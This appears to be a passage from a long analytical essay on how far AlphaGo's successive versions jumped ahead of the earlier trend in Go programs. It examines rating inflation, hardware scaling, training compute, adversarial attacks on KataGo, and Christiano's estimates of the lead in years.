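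AlphaGo Lee had the same general design as AlphaGo Fan, with larger networks trained for longer. The main change was that the value network learned from fast games in which AlphaGo played itself with its full search, instead of from games between policy networks. The DeepMind team repeated this several times, so each better program produced better data for the next. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

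AlphaGo Master appeared online around the new year under the account names Magister and Master. Fortune (2017) reported that it had won all 60 of its unofficial games against leading professionals, including Ke Jie, the world's top player. In May 2017 it also beat Ke in a formal match in Wuzhen, China. Master ran on only one machine with four TPUs. Like its predecessors, it was first trained on human games, but it had a new network and learning method.

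The new network combined the separate policy and value networks into one with two outputs. It was also a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Silver and colleagues tested both changes by training four networks on the same games. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600. Together, these gains slightly exceed the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. The figures come from games between very similar programs, so they may be too high, but they suggest that network design explains much of Master's improvement.

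AlphaGo Zero used the same design without any human games. It began with random weights and played itself, searching 1,600 times before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For every position, training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term shrinks as the network's estimate v gets closer to the actual result z. The second shrinks as its move probabilities p get closer to π, the share of the search that each move received. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so copying the search improves the network. The better network then makes the next search stronger. Zero also had no playouts, and its input was just the stones on the board, their recent history and whose turn it was.

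After training for three days on 4.9 million games, Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with the same time limits as in Seoul. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat Master 89–11. The table lists the ratings from both papers.

| Player | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Fuego | 16 CPUs | 1148 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1298 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1929 |
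| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| Fan Hui | – | 2908 |
| Zero's network without search | – | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 (2016 paper), 3144 (2017 paper) |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network without search was almost as strong as the full AlphaGo Fan program. The 2015 policy network was rated only 1517 without search.

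### Do games between programs stretch the ratings?

Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan and Lee in the rating calculation because they acknowledge that, without some human results, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias." A slightly improved program can win most games against its previous version, because both evaluate positions in the same way and the newer one searches slightly further ahead. The same improvement may matter less against a person, who makes other kinds of mistakes.

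This helps only up to the level of Lee Sedol. The 4–1 score alone would put Lee about 240 points below AlphaGo Lee, at roughly 3500. Master's 60 wins mean it was probably at least 480 points stronger than its average opponent. If those opponents were also around 3500, the human games support a rating of about 4000 or higher. The other 850 points of Master's rating come from games between programs.

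Large rating gaps are also difficult to measure. A gap of 1,119 points, as between AlphaGo Lee and Master, means that the weaker program wins about one game in 630. If it won two in 630, the gap would be 120 points smaller. The smaller gap between Master and Zero predicts their own games fairly reliably. Their ratings, from games at five seconds a move, predict that Zero should score 87% against Master, and it scored 89% with two hours a side.

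Handicaps are another way to check the ratings. Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen for the *American Go E-Journal*, wrote that Silver said AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Power (2017), the journal's correspondent in Japan, also reported a three-stone gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee, but noted that the figure was theoretical. The Elo gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee is 595 points, or about 200 per stone, and the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master is 1,119 points, or about 370 per stone. The increase could be a sign of stretching, but a stone is also worth more Elo points among stronger players. Silver warned that these stones may not convert into human handicaps. Some professionals at Wuzhen thought that an AlphaGo with a three-stone lead would play slackly and let its opponent catch up.

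The gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan matters more for judging the break in trend than anything that happened in 2017. Here the tournament ratings conflict with human ranks. They put Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, 979 points above Crazy Stone, or 4.3 ranks at the KGS rate for dan players. Crazy Stone held 6 dan on KGS, and the European scale puts a 2 dan professional only 1.3 ranks above an amateur 6 dan. Crazy Stone's match against the German 6 dan Franz-Josef Dickhut suggests a gap of 2.7 ranks, larger than the European scale implies. Dickhut was about 0.8 ranks stronger than the program, and his European rating was 1.9 ranks below the standard rating of a 2 dan professional.

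One possible explanation is that AlphaGo did better against other programs than against people of the same strength. If Fan was between 1.3 and 2.7 ranks above Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo was 232 points above Fan, then AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was about 530 to 840 points, not 1,211. Another is that the ten games against Fan understated AlphaGo's lead over him, in which case the 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone could be correct. The short time limit may also have hurt Crazy Stone, which had earned its KGS rank in slower games. It is unclear which of these mattered most, so any estimate of AlphaGo's jump should allow for a lead of about 500 to 1,200 points.

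The results between programs do not all fit a single rating scale either. Based on the ratings, AlphaGo should have won 89% of its four-stone games against Crazy Stone and 94% against Zen, but it won 77% and 86%. The version without a value network should have beaten the version without playouts in 80% of games, but it won only 61%.

Having many versions of AlphaGo in one tournament can make this worse. Extra copies of a program affect ratings only when the results don't fit one scale. A program that happens to do well against one opponent then gains rating points from every near-copy of that opponent, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* points out. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the copies need not be identical and that Elo's prediction errors can grow very quickly as more copies are added.

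The best-known inconsistency in DeepMind's data is a cycle in which a value-network variant beat a policy-network variant, which beat Zen, which beat the value-network variant. This cycle is less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals in the *Nature* paper are so wide that Zen's win over the value-network variant must come from about five games, which Zen won 3–2, so the value-network variant could easily have been the stronger of the two. The policy-network variant's perfect score against Zen comes from about seven games, but it is much harder to explain as luck. Given their ratings, the chance of seven straight wins was about one in seven million. Either the variant's style was unusually effective against Zen or something went wrong in those games.

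### Weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

Attacks on KataGo in 2022 gave much stronger evidence that one number cannot describe a Go program. KataGo is a free program that learned mainly from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, and is much stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent trained only by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When searching for moves, this opponent used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

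The opponent won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps a move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. Even with ten million steps a move, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the same opponent. The opponent won by letting KataGo form a large ring of stones around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before the capture.

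According to the Elo formula, the opponent should be about 620 points stronger than KataGo, but it has lost to amateurs who would have almost no chance against KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the opponent's strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo account on KGS in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones.

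KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions of this kind. The original attack soon stopped working, but new versions still worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, each against newly trained opponents.

| Defence | Search steps a move | Games lost to a new opponent |
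|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these opponents won by capturing rings, though the rings differed in shape and size. A fifth found a new weakness. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to bring a dead group back to life. This worked in 91% of games at 512 search steps, but less well when KataGo searched more. The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, and each held up well against the attacks it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that meets only its own style learns little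 about positions it never creates.

AlphaGo may well have had similar weaknesses, but DeepMind never released it, so outsiders could not look for them. The closest test was on a copy of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* mentions that another group trained an opponent that beat this copy in 90% of games when the copy did not search, and in 65% when the copy searched 800 steps a move.

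Weaknesses like these limit what AlphaGo's rating means, but they hardly affect the comparison with earlier programs, which had them too. Any program's rating describes its results against opponents who are mostly trying to play good Go.

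## How much of the gain came from hardware, data and staff?

AlphaGo Fan ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs in DeepMind's tournament, had 32 CPUs and no GPUs. On 8 March 2016, the day before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage, who studied the pace of AI progress, argued that Crazy Stone was the best that a small team could do with modest hardware, while AlphaGo was the best that a large team of experts could do with a huge cluster. The gap in strength between them therefore doesn't show how much Go programs had improved with equal hardware and staff.

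Brundage wanted to adjust the comparison for computing power, training data and staff. He found no other Go program of the time that used more than about 36 CPUs. DeepMind had also collected a large set of human games, and 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Darkforest. Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but somewhat less sudden than the press coverage suggested. He left open whether it was above a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

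### The same program on 1 to 280 GPUs

The hardware part of this argument is the easiest to test, because DeepMind ran AlphaGo on 14 configurations with two seconds per move. The table shows eight of them. A search thread follows one path through the tree at a time, so a program with 40 threads explores 40 paths at once.

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Rating | Points gained per doubling of GPUs |
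|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3168 | 42 |

The largest version was 987 points stronger than the smallest, and more than half of that gain came from the second GPU. Going from 2 GPUs to 280 added 430 points, or about 60 per doubling.

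With one GPU, AlphaGo probably had too few network evaluations. The GPU took about 5 milliseconds per position, so it could evaluate about 400 positions in two seconds, and the policy and value networks had to share it. In the same time, the CPUs could run tens of thousands of playouts. The one-GPU version was therefore close to an ordinary Monte Carlo program with a few network evaluations added, so it is a poor baseline for measuring how much more hardware helps a complete AlphaGo.

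The step from 8 GPUs to 64 raised the rating very little, but the 64-GPU version had only 12 search threads, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the extra GPUs. On a single machine with 8 GPUs, cutting the threads from 40 to 16 lowered the rating by 112 points, and cutting them to 8 lowered it by 225. The individual steps are also uncertain because DeepMind played few games between the large versions. The 176-GPU version was rated higher than the 112-GPU version but won only 36% of their games. The average from 8 to 280 GPUs, 54 points per doubling, is more reliable than any single step.

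The one-GPU version of AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone and 293 above Zen, so it would be expected to win 81% and 84% of games against them. Brundage wrote that it was only slightly stronger than those programs, but the gap is more than one amateur rank, and AlphaGo had two seconds a move in its tests while the other programs had five in theirs. The comparison is indirect, because the one-GPU version played only other versions of AlphaGo. It won 4% of its games against the eight-GPU version, which suggests a gap of about 550 points, not the 709 in the ratings. The one-GPU version could therefore have been about 400 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

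Brundage's point is more convincing for the Zen of January 2016. By then Zen had a neural network and was about one rank stronger on KGS, which would have removed most of the one-GPU version's lead.

### What extra power bought earlier programs

Earlier Monte Carlo programs also gained from extra hardware. In the scaling curves Grace reproduced for Pachi and MoGo, each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. At that rate, a program wins about 64% of its games against a copy with half the computing power.

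Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) measured the decline more closely in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* by having MoGo play against itself, with one side given twice as many playouts per move as the other.

| Playouts per move for the weaker side | Stronger side's wins, 9×9 | Stronger side's wins, 19×19 | Elo gain, 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 90.5% | 392 |
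| 4,000 | 68.7% | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the gain from doubling the playouts was more than six times as large at 1,000 playouts as at 256,000. At short thinking times, MoGo running on 32 machines won 95% of its full-board games against a single-machine version, a gain of about 100 points per doubling of machines. Bourki and colleagues warn that all these figures come from self-play, and that the improvement against people or other kinds of program is much smaller.

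Some positions explain why the gains fade. In one test, MoGo had already won a race to capture, so another move there would be wasted. It correctly played elsewhere every time with 1,000 playouts but only 58% of the time with 30,000, although a beginner could see the right answer. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) tested ten leading programs on two other kinds of difficult position. A few of the best programs could solve most of them through good playouts, but searching the whole board was a poor way to find the answers. Programs needed to judge such positions better, and more hardware could not make up for that.

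AlphaGo gained 54 points per doubling from 8 to 280 GPUs, close to MoGo's 60 at its highest setting. The two programs therefore seem to have gained about equally from extra computing power at the top of their ranges, even though AlphaGo was far stronger.

### Why the historical figure measures something else

Thompson and colleagues plotted the ratings of Go programs since 1990 against the computing power each one used, with 104 observations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an average gain of 246 rating points, or 74 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings.

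A scaling test runs the same program on different hardware. The historical line compares different programs from different years, so it also includes improvements in method. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power takes three years to arrive and adds 150 points to any given program, and better methods add another 100 points over the same three years. A scaling test would show a gain of 150 points per tenfold increase, but the historical line would rise by 250.

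Thompson and colleagues give two reasons for thinking the link is causal. Developers in such fields run experiments which show that extra computing power helps, and they would not have spent so much on it otherwise. This is good evidence that hardware helped, but it doesn't establish that hardware alone accounted for 246 points. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

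Including those changes can be an advantage, because the historical line captures some of the effect of cheap GPUs making neural networks practical, which a scaling test of Crazy Stone could never show. The line is therefore better than a scaling test for estimating what decades of cheaper computing did for Go, but less useful for estimating how much a bigger cluster would have improved an existing program.

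It is also a rough guide to any one program, because the typical error is about 400 points. The 246 points are on the European scale and equal about 560 ordinary Elo points at the KGS rate for dan players.

Grace also attributed about half of the progress in Go to hardware, but she based this on the scaling curves. Her estimate is a share of the improvement over time, while the 49% is a share of the differences between programs, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

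### An estimate for AlphaGo's cluster

AlphaGo Fan's rating was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone's. One way to estimate how much of that gap came from hardware would be to run Crazy Stone on AlphaGo Fan's cluster. Brundage suggested such a test, but nobody published one, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

Crazy Stone could not use GPUs. If it had run on all of AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs, it would have had 38 times as many CPUs as it did, or 5.2 doublings. At 60 to 100 points per doubling, this would have added about 310 to 520 points. The lower rate is probably closer. If Crazy Stone ran about 1,000 playouts per second on each CPU, as AlphaGo did, it already ran some 160,000 playouts in five seconds, which is near the top of MoGo's range.

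A more generous calculation also gives Crazy Stone enough extra CPUs to replace AlphaGo's GPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared several chips from 2015. On a network that seems to be AlphaGo's, one chip of an Nvidia K80 GPU was 1.6 times as fast as an 18-core CPU, or about as fast as 29 cores. If AlphaGo's GPUs were similar and each CPU in DeepMind's list was one core, the whole cluster was equivalent to about 6,300 cores, which is 7.6 doublings from Crazy Stone's 32.

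| Assumption | Points from hardware | Points left over |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's CPUs, 60 per doubling | 310 | 900 |
| Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's CPUs, 100 per doubling | 520 | 690 |
| Crazy Stone on 6,300 cores, 60 per doubling | 460 | 750 |
| Crazy Stone on 6,300 cores, 100 per doubling | 760 | 450 |
| AlphaGo, from 1 GPU to 176 | 960 | 250 |

The last row is the most favourable to Brundage, with hardware explaining about four fifths of the lead. But most of those 960 points came from hardware and method together, because the GPUs would have been no use without the neural networks. The rows above it are a fairer measure of what hardware alone could do. They put its share at between a quarter and just over three fifths of the lead, and the lower half of that range is more likely.

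The lead may be smaller than 1,211 points, because games between programs can exaggerate differences in strength. The gains per doubling have the same problem, since most were measured in self-play. The shares are therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the point figures, but neither is precise.

Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for Go peaked twice, first when MoGo ran on supercomputers in 2008 and again when AlphaGo played Lee. Within a few years, Zen overtook the supercomputer version of MoGo while running on a handful of PCs, so a large cluster was probably not the main thing Go programs lacked before AlphaGo.

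### Data and staff

The human games explain less of AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind trained the policy network on much the same KGS games it had used for its 2014 network. Clark and Storkey had used about half as many games from the same server, so other programmers could obtain similar data. Until about 2014, though, those programmers lacked a method that could make good use of so many positions.

The 30 million games that DeepMind generated to train the value network were harder to match, but they were a product of computing power. Later results suggest that human games were useful but not essential. Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on the KGS games, and it predicted 60.4% of human moves. Zero, which had seen no human games, was playing better than that network within 24 hours of training.

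The effect of staff is harder to assess because nobody can rerun the project with half the people. Grace lists Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi and The Many Faces of Go among the programs that individuals or pairs developed, while university groups wrote MoGo and Fuego. The AlphaGo paper credits eight people with the search, twelve with the neural networks and four with the system for testing strength, with some overlap. A programmer working alone had to do all of this. The larger team probably shortened the project considerably, particularly as David Silver and Aja Huang already had long experience with Go programs.

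Whether to adjust for staff depends on the question. Brundage was right that faster progress is less surprising when a well-funded team of experts takes up a problem that others have worked on in pairs. But much of what the staff produced was the method, including the value network, so subtracting the effect of staff from AlphaGo's rating would remove the improvement that the comparison is meant to measure.

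### Stronger programs on fewer chips

The main evidence against a hardware explanation came after Brundage wrote. AlphaGo Master and Zero each played on one machine with four TPUs, and both were rated more than 1,000 points above AlphaGo Lee, which used 48. Okun reported from Wuzhen that Master used about one tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation.

Jouppi and colleagues found that a TPU ran convolutional networks about 25 times as fast as one K80 chip. By that measure, Master's four TPUs were equivalent to about 100 GPUs, compared with 176 for AlphaGo Fan and roughly 1,200 for AlphaGo Lee. A chart from DeepMind (2017) shows power consumption falling from more than 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to a barely visible bar for Master. This drop is much larger than the drop in computing power because a TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. DeepMind credited hardware gains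 at first and algorithms more recently.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much hardware contributed to each later version's gain. AlphaGo Lee had about seven times as much network computing power as AlphaGo Fan, or 2.8 doublings. At 54 points per doubling, the extra computing power explains about 150 of the 595 points between them. Brundage had extended DeepMind's scaling curve to five minutes a move and found that more hardware and thinking time might be enough to reach Lee Sedol's level, around 3500. AlphaGo Lee reached 3739 without the extra time, in games at five seconds a move.

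Master then gained 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee with one twelfth as many TPUs. At 54 points per doubling, that reduction in computing power should have lowered its rating by about 190 points, so the improvement on equal hardware was about 1,300 points. Even if Master's true rating was only about 4000, which is roughly what its games against people support, the improvement was still about 450 points.

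The blogger srconstantin took up Brundage's argument, noting that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear growth in Elo, or less, and therefore doubted that AlphaGo broke the trend at all. But the same relationship makes Master very hard to explain by hardware. At 54 points per doubling, the 1,700 points between AlphaGo Fan and Master would have required billions of times as much computing power, yet Master had less than AlphaGo Fan.

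### Power in play and power in training

All these comparisons count the hardware a program used while playing, not the hardware used to train it. Reports often confuse the two. Scientific American, for example, wrote that AlphaGo Zero's training involved four TPUs, but four TPUs is what it used to play its matches.

We can estimate the hardware needed to train AlphaGo Zero from the published figures. In its three-day run, it played 4.9 million games against itself and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves per game, that is about 392 million seconds of search time. If each search used a machine with four TPUs, finishing in three days would take about 1,500 machines, or 6,000 TPUs. Searching several games at once on the same chips would reduce this number, but four TPUs would still be far too few. The 40-day version played almost six times as many games with a network twice as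 deep.

AlphaGo Fan's training used much less computing power. Training the policy network took three weeks on 50 GPUs, refining it through self-play took another day, and training the value network took a week, or 1,450 GPU-days in all. Generating the 30 million games for the value network might have taken another 350, at 5 milliseconds a move, bringing the total to about 1,800. Zero's three-day run took about 18,000 TPU-days, or 450,000 GPU-days at 25 GPUs per TPU. Zero therefore used perhaps 250 times as much computing power in training as AlphaGo Fan, although it used less in play. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, Zero's training used about 25 times as much.

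Silver and colleagues point out that Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. That comparison leaves out the number of chips, so it understates the computing power used to train Zero.

Some of the later improvement that looks like better method therefore came from computing power used for training before the match. The new network design is an exception, because its gain of about 1,200 points was measured by comparing networks trained on the same games. DeepMind did not report how many training games Master played, so it is unclear how much of Master's strength came from its design and how much from longer training.

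## How many years ahead of the earlier trend was AlphaGo?

By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Fan was about six years ahead of the earlier trend, and AlphaGo Zero, two years later, was about fourteen years ahead. Both figures are probably too high. Correcting for hardware and inflated ratings lowers them to roughly two to five years for AlphaGo Fan and between six and thirteen for AlphaGo Zero.

### The calculation

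The lead in years is AlphaGo's rating lead divided by the earlier yearly gain, minus the years since the baseline program.

In DeepMind's tournament, the best earlier program was Crazy Stone, rated 1929. AlphaGo Lee was rated 1,810 points higher, a gain that would have taken 9.05 years at 200 points a year. If Crazy Stone's rating dates from October 2015, when AlphaGo played Fan Hui, then five months of that time had passed when AlphaGo Lee played in March 2016, so it was 8.6 years ahead of the trend.

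That date is debatable. The *Nature* paper that announced AlphaGo lists the program as the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, with a KGS rank of 6 dan, but Zen had already held 6 dan in March 2012, so the table gives both dates. The rate of 84 points a year comes from Thompson and colleagues. The rate of 230 points a year equals one stone a year at DeepMind's conversion rate.

| AlphaGo version | Lead over Crazy Stone | Baseline date | Years since baseline | Years ahead at 84 a year | At 200 a year | At 230 a year |
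|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, October 2015 | 1,211 | October 2015 | 0 | 14.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Lee, March 2016 | 1,810 | October 2015 | 0.4 | 21.1 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Zero, October 2017 | 3,256 | October 2015 | 2.0 | 36.8 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| Fan, October 2015 | 1,211 | March 2012 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Lee, March 2016 | 1,810 | March 2012 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Zero, October 2017 | 3,256 | March 2012 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 10.7 | 8.6 |

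Using a rate of 84 points a year changes the answer most, but is a mistake because those are European rating points. For programs around 6 dan, that rate equals about 195 ordinary Elo points a year, so the column for 200 a year is the closest match.

Without that column, the estimate depends most on the version of AlphaGo. At 200 points a year, using AlphaGo Zero instead of AlphaGo Fan adds about eight years. Moving the baseline from 2015 to 2012 subtracts 3.6 years, and raising the rate from 200 to 230 subtracts two years at most.

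Rates outside the table can change the estimate more. At 60 points a year, the pace from 2012 to early 2016, AlphaGo Fan was 20 years ahead. At 130, the average since 1983, it was 9.3 years ahead. At 240, the average since 2006, it was five years ahead, and at 400, the pace from 2006 to 2012, it was three.

Dating the baseline to 2012 assumes that programs did not improve between then and October 2015. That would have put them 3.6 years behind the earlier trend, and more than half of AlphaGo Fan's jump would only have made up lost ground. Had the pace of 400 points a year continued from March 2012, programs would have gained about 1,430 points by October 2015, slightly more than AlphaGo Fan's lead.

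Even so, 2015 is the better date to count from, because DeepMind tested the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, which may well have been stronger than any program of 2012. Counting from 2012 also fits badly with a rate averaged up to 2015, which already includes the slow years.

### Stronger baselines and less hardware

Crazy Stone was probably not the best program for long. Zen reached 7 dan in January 2016, which would put it about 226 points above Crazy Stone, at about 2155 on DeepMind's scale. The table converts AlphaGo Fan's lead over this and other baselines into years, assuming progress of 200 points a year. If the baseline program came after the October 2015 match, the calculation adds the time between the two.

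| Comparison for AlphaGo Fan | Lead in points | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, DeepMind's ratings | 1,211 | 6.1 |
| Zen with a neural network, January 2016 | 985 | 5.2 |
| Zen, by its own team's estimate, March 2016 | 500 | 2.9 |
| Crazy Stone, judged by human ranks and the Fan Hui games | 530–840 | 2.7–4.2 |
| Crazy Stone, DeepMind's ratings minus the hardware share | 450–900 | 2.3–4.5 |

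Comparing AlphaGo with the newer Zen shortens its lead by only about a year. The lead shrinks more if we doubt DeepMind's rating gap or deduct the effect of hardware. Making both corrections would leave about 200 to 630 points, or one to three years.

Faster computers also contributed a lot to the earlier trend. Dividing the remaining 450 to 900 points by 200 a year therefore estimates how long ordinary programs on steadily improving computers would have taken to match AlphaGo's methods on an ordinary machine, rather than years of progress in software alone. If half of the earlier improvement came from hardware, as Grace estimated in 2013, software had been adding only about 100 points a year, and AlphaGo Fan was 4.5 to 9 years ahead in software. This range, which deducts hardware from both the lead and the trend, includes the original six years.

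The hardware deduction matters less for AlphaGo Zero. Zero played on less computing power than AlphaGo Fan, so hardware during play explains at most the same 310 to 760 points, or 1.6 to 3.8 years of its 14.3-year lead. Inflated ratings are a bigger worry. Games against people support a rating of roughly 4000 for AlphaGo Master. If Zero was 327 points above that, it was ten years ahead of the trend before the hardware deduction and six to eight years ahead after it. These estimates don't account for the much larger amount of computing power that DeepMind used to train Zero.

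The same rates also imply when programs would have matched Fan Hui and Lee Sedol without AlphaGo. At 200 points a year from October 2015, Crazy Stone's successors would have matched Fan in about 2020 by DeepMind's ratings, or in 2017 or 2018 if human ranks measure the gap better. Lee was roughly 600 points above Fan, so the programs would have matched him about three years later, between 2020 and 2023. The *Nature* paper said that a win over a professional had been thought to be at least ten years away, but the trend implied about half that time.

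### Christiano's estimate, from five years to ten

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in September 2021 during an online discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress. He raised his estimate several times in one conversation. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, expected sudden jumps and thought AlphaGo supported this view.

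He first compared AlphaGo Fan with the best programs of 2012, which he put at 4 or 5 dan. AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones stronger about four years later, and extra hardware accounted for one of those stones. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, so by this count AlphaGo Fan was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

But AlphaGo Fan was an early prototype that was still improving quickly, so Christiano thought a later version would give a fairer measure. He used the final ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper, although he called the program AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero was about 8 stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. He attributed about 3 stones to computing power and suggested that the program was six years ahead. He then reduced this to about five years because he suspected that DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin.

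Yudkowsky objected to using stones as the unit, and Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. He put the program about 3,200 points above the 2012 system and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. That gave 16 years of progress in five years, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for inflated self-play ratings, which left seven to nine years.

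Most of the increase came from two small changes in his assumptions. He switched from a trend of one stone (230 Elo points) a year to 200 points a year, which added about two years. He also deducted two years for hardware instead of three, which added another year.

In a later edit, Christiano gave ten years as his best guess and conceded that this was "just a lot bigger than 5." He added that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level, but he didn't show how this led to ten years.

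Ten years is still a reasonable estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Christiano subtracted five years because he treated the baseline as a 2012 system, but the rating he used belongs to the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone. Subtracting two years instead puts AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead of the trend, or 12 after his hardware deduction. Subtracting another two years, a modest allowance for inflated ratings, leaves ten.

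His final estimate of ten years and his opening remark about AlphaGo Fan are both plausible. The estimate covers everything DeepMind achieved up to October 2017, including several redesigns of the program, not just the jump that people saw when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

### The ten-year threshold

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength" (quoted by Brundage). AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress. It compares each new record with the one before it, so AlphaGo's rise has to be split into steps. The table converts each step to years at 200 points a year, using the ratings from Silver and colleagues for the later versions.

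| Step | Points gained | Months between the two | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | 1,211 | 0 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 5 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Lee to Master | 1,119 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Master to Zero | 327 | 9 | 0.9 |

No step reaches ten years. AlphaGo Fan would be more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend only if programs had been gaining less than 121 points a year. The average since 1983 was about 130, but that figure depends on a guess about the level of the 1983 programs, and a slightly different guess would put AlphaGo Fan more than ten years ahead. At the faster average rate since 2006, it was well under ten years ahead.

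The four steps together add up to about 14 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is over the threshold. Someone who saw only Crazy Stone in 2015 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would therefore record a moderate discontinuity. But DeepMind showed the intermediate versions in public, and counting them as one advance would hide the order in which the improvements came.

AI Impacts does not seem to have published a discontinuity study of Go. Its main investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including chess but not Go. The list of pages on its wiki doesn't include such a study either, though the group keeps unfinished cases on a separate page and may have started one. On her page about Go for the group, Grace finds that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, taking 2017 as the end date, but she does not test for a jump along the way.

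AI Impacts also mentions, on its page about the likelihood of sudden AI progress, the claim that DeepMind's AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several board games with the same system. The group had not investigated the claim, and it questioned whether anyone had previously put much effort into that goal.

A jump of about ten years would not have been unusual in AI Impacts' collection, where 20 of the 38 trends contained at least one jump that large. But the researchers had chosen areas where they expected jumps, so the share is probably much lower among ordinary technologies.

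### No comparable jump in chess

Chess programs improved much more evenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 1984 and 2018. It used the best program at the end of each year, rated from thousands of games at tournament speed.

The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was worth four years by this count, and part of it came from new hardware. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also jumped around then without changing their hardware, so the new program was clearly better. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, and the jump on that list was larger than on the other two by roughly the same amount.

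Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. At that pace, gaining the 1,211 points of AlphaGo Fan's lead would take about 32 years. The lead equals fewer years of progress in Go partly because Go programs had been improving so quickly.

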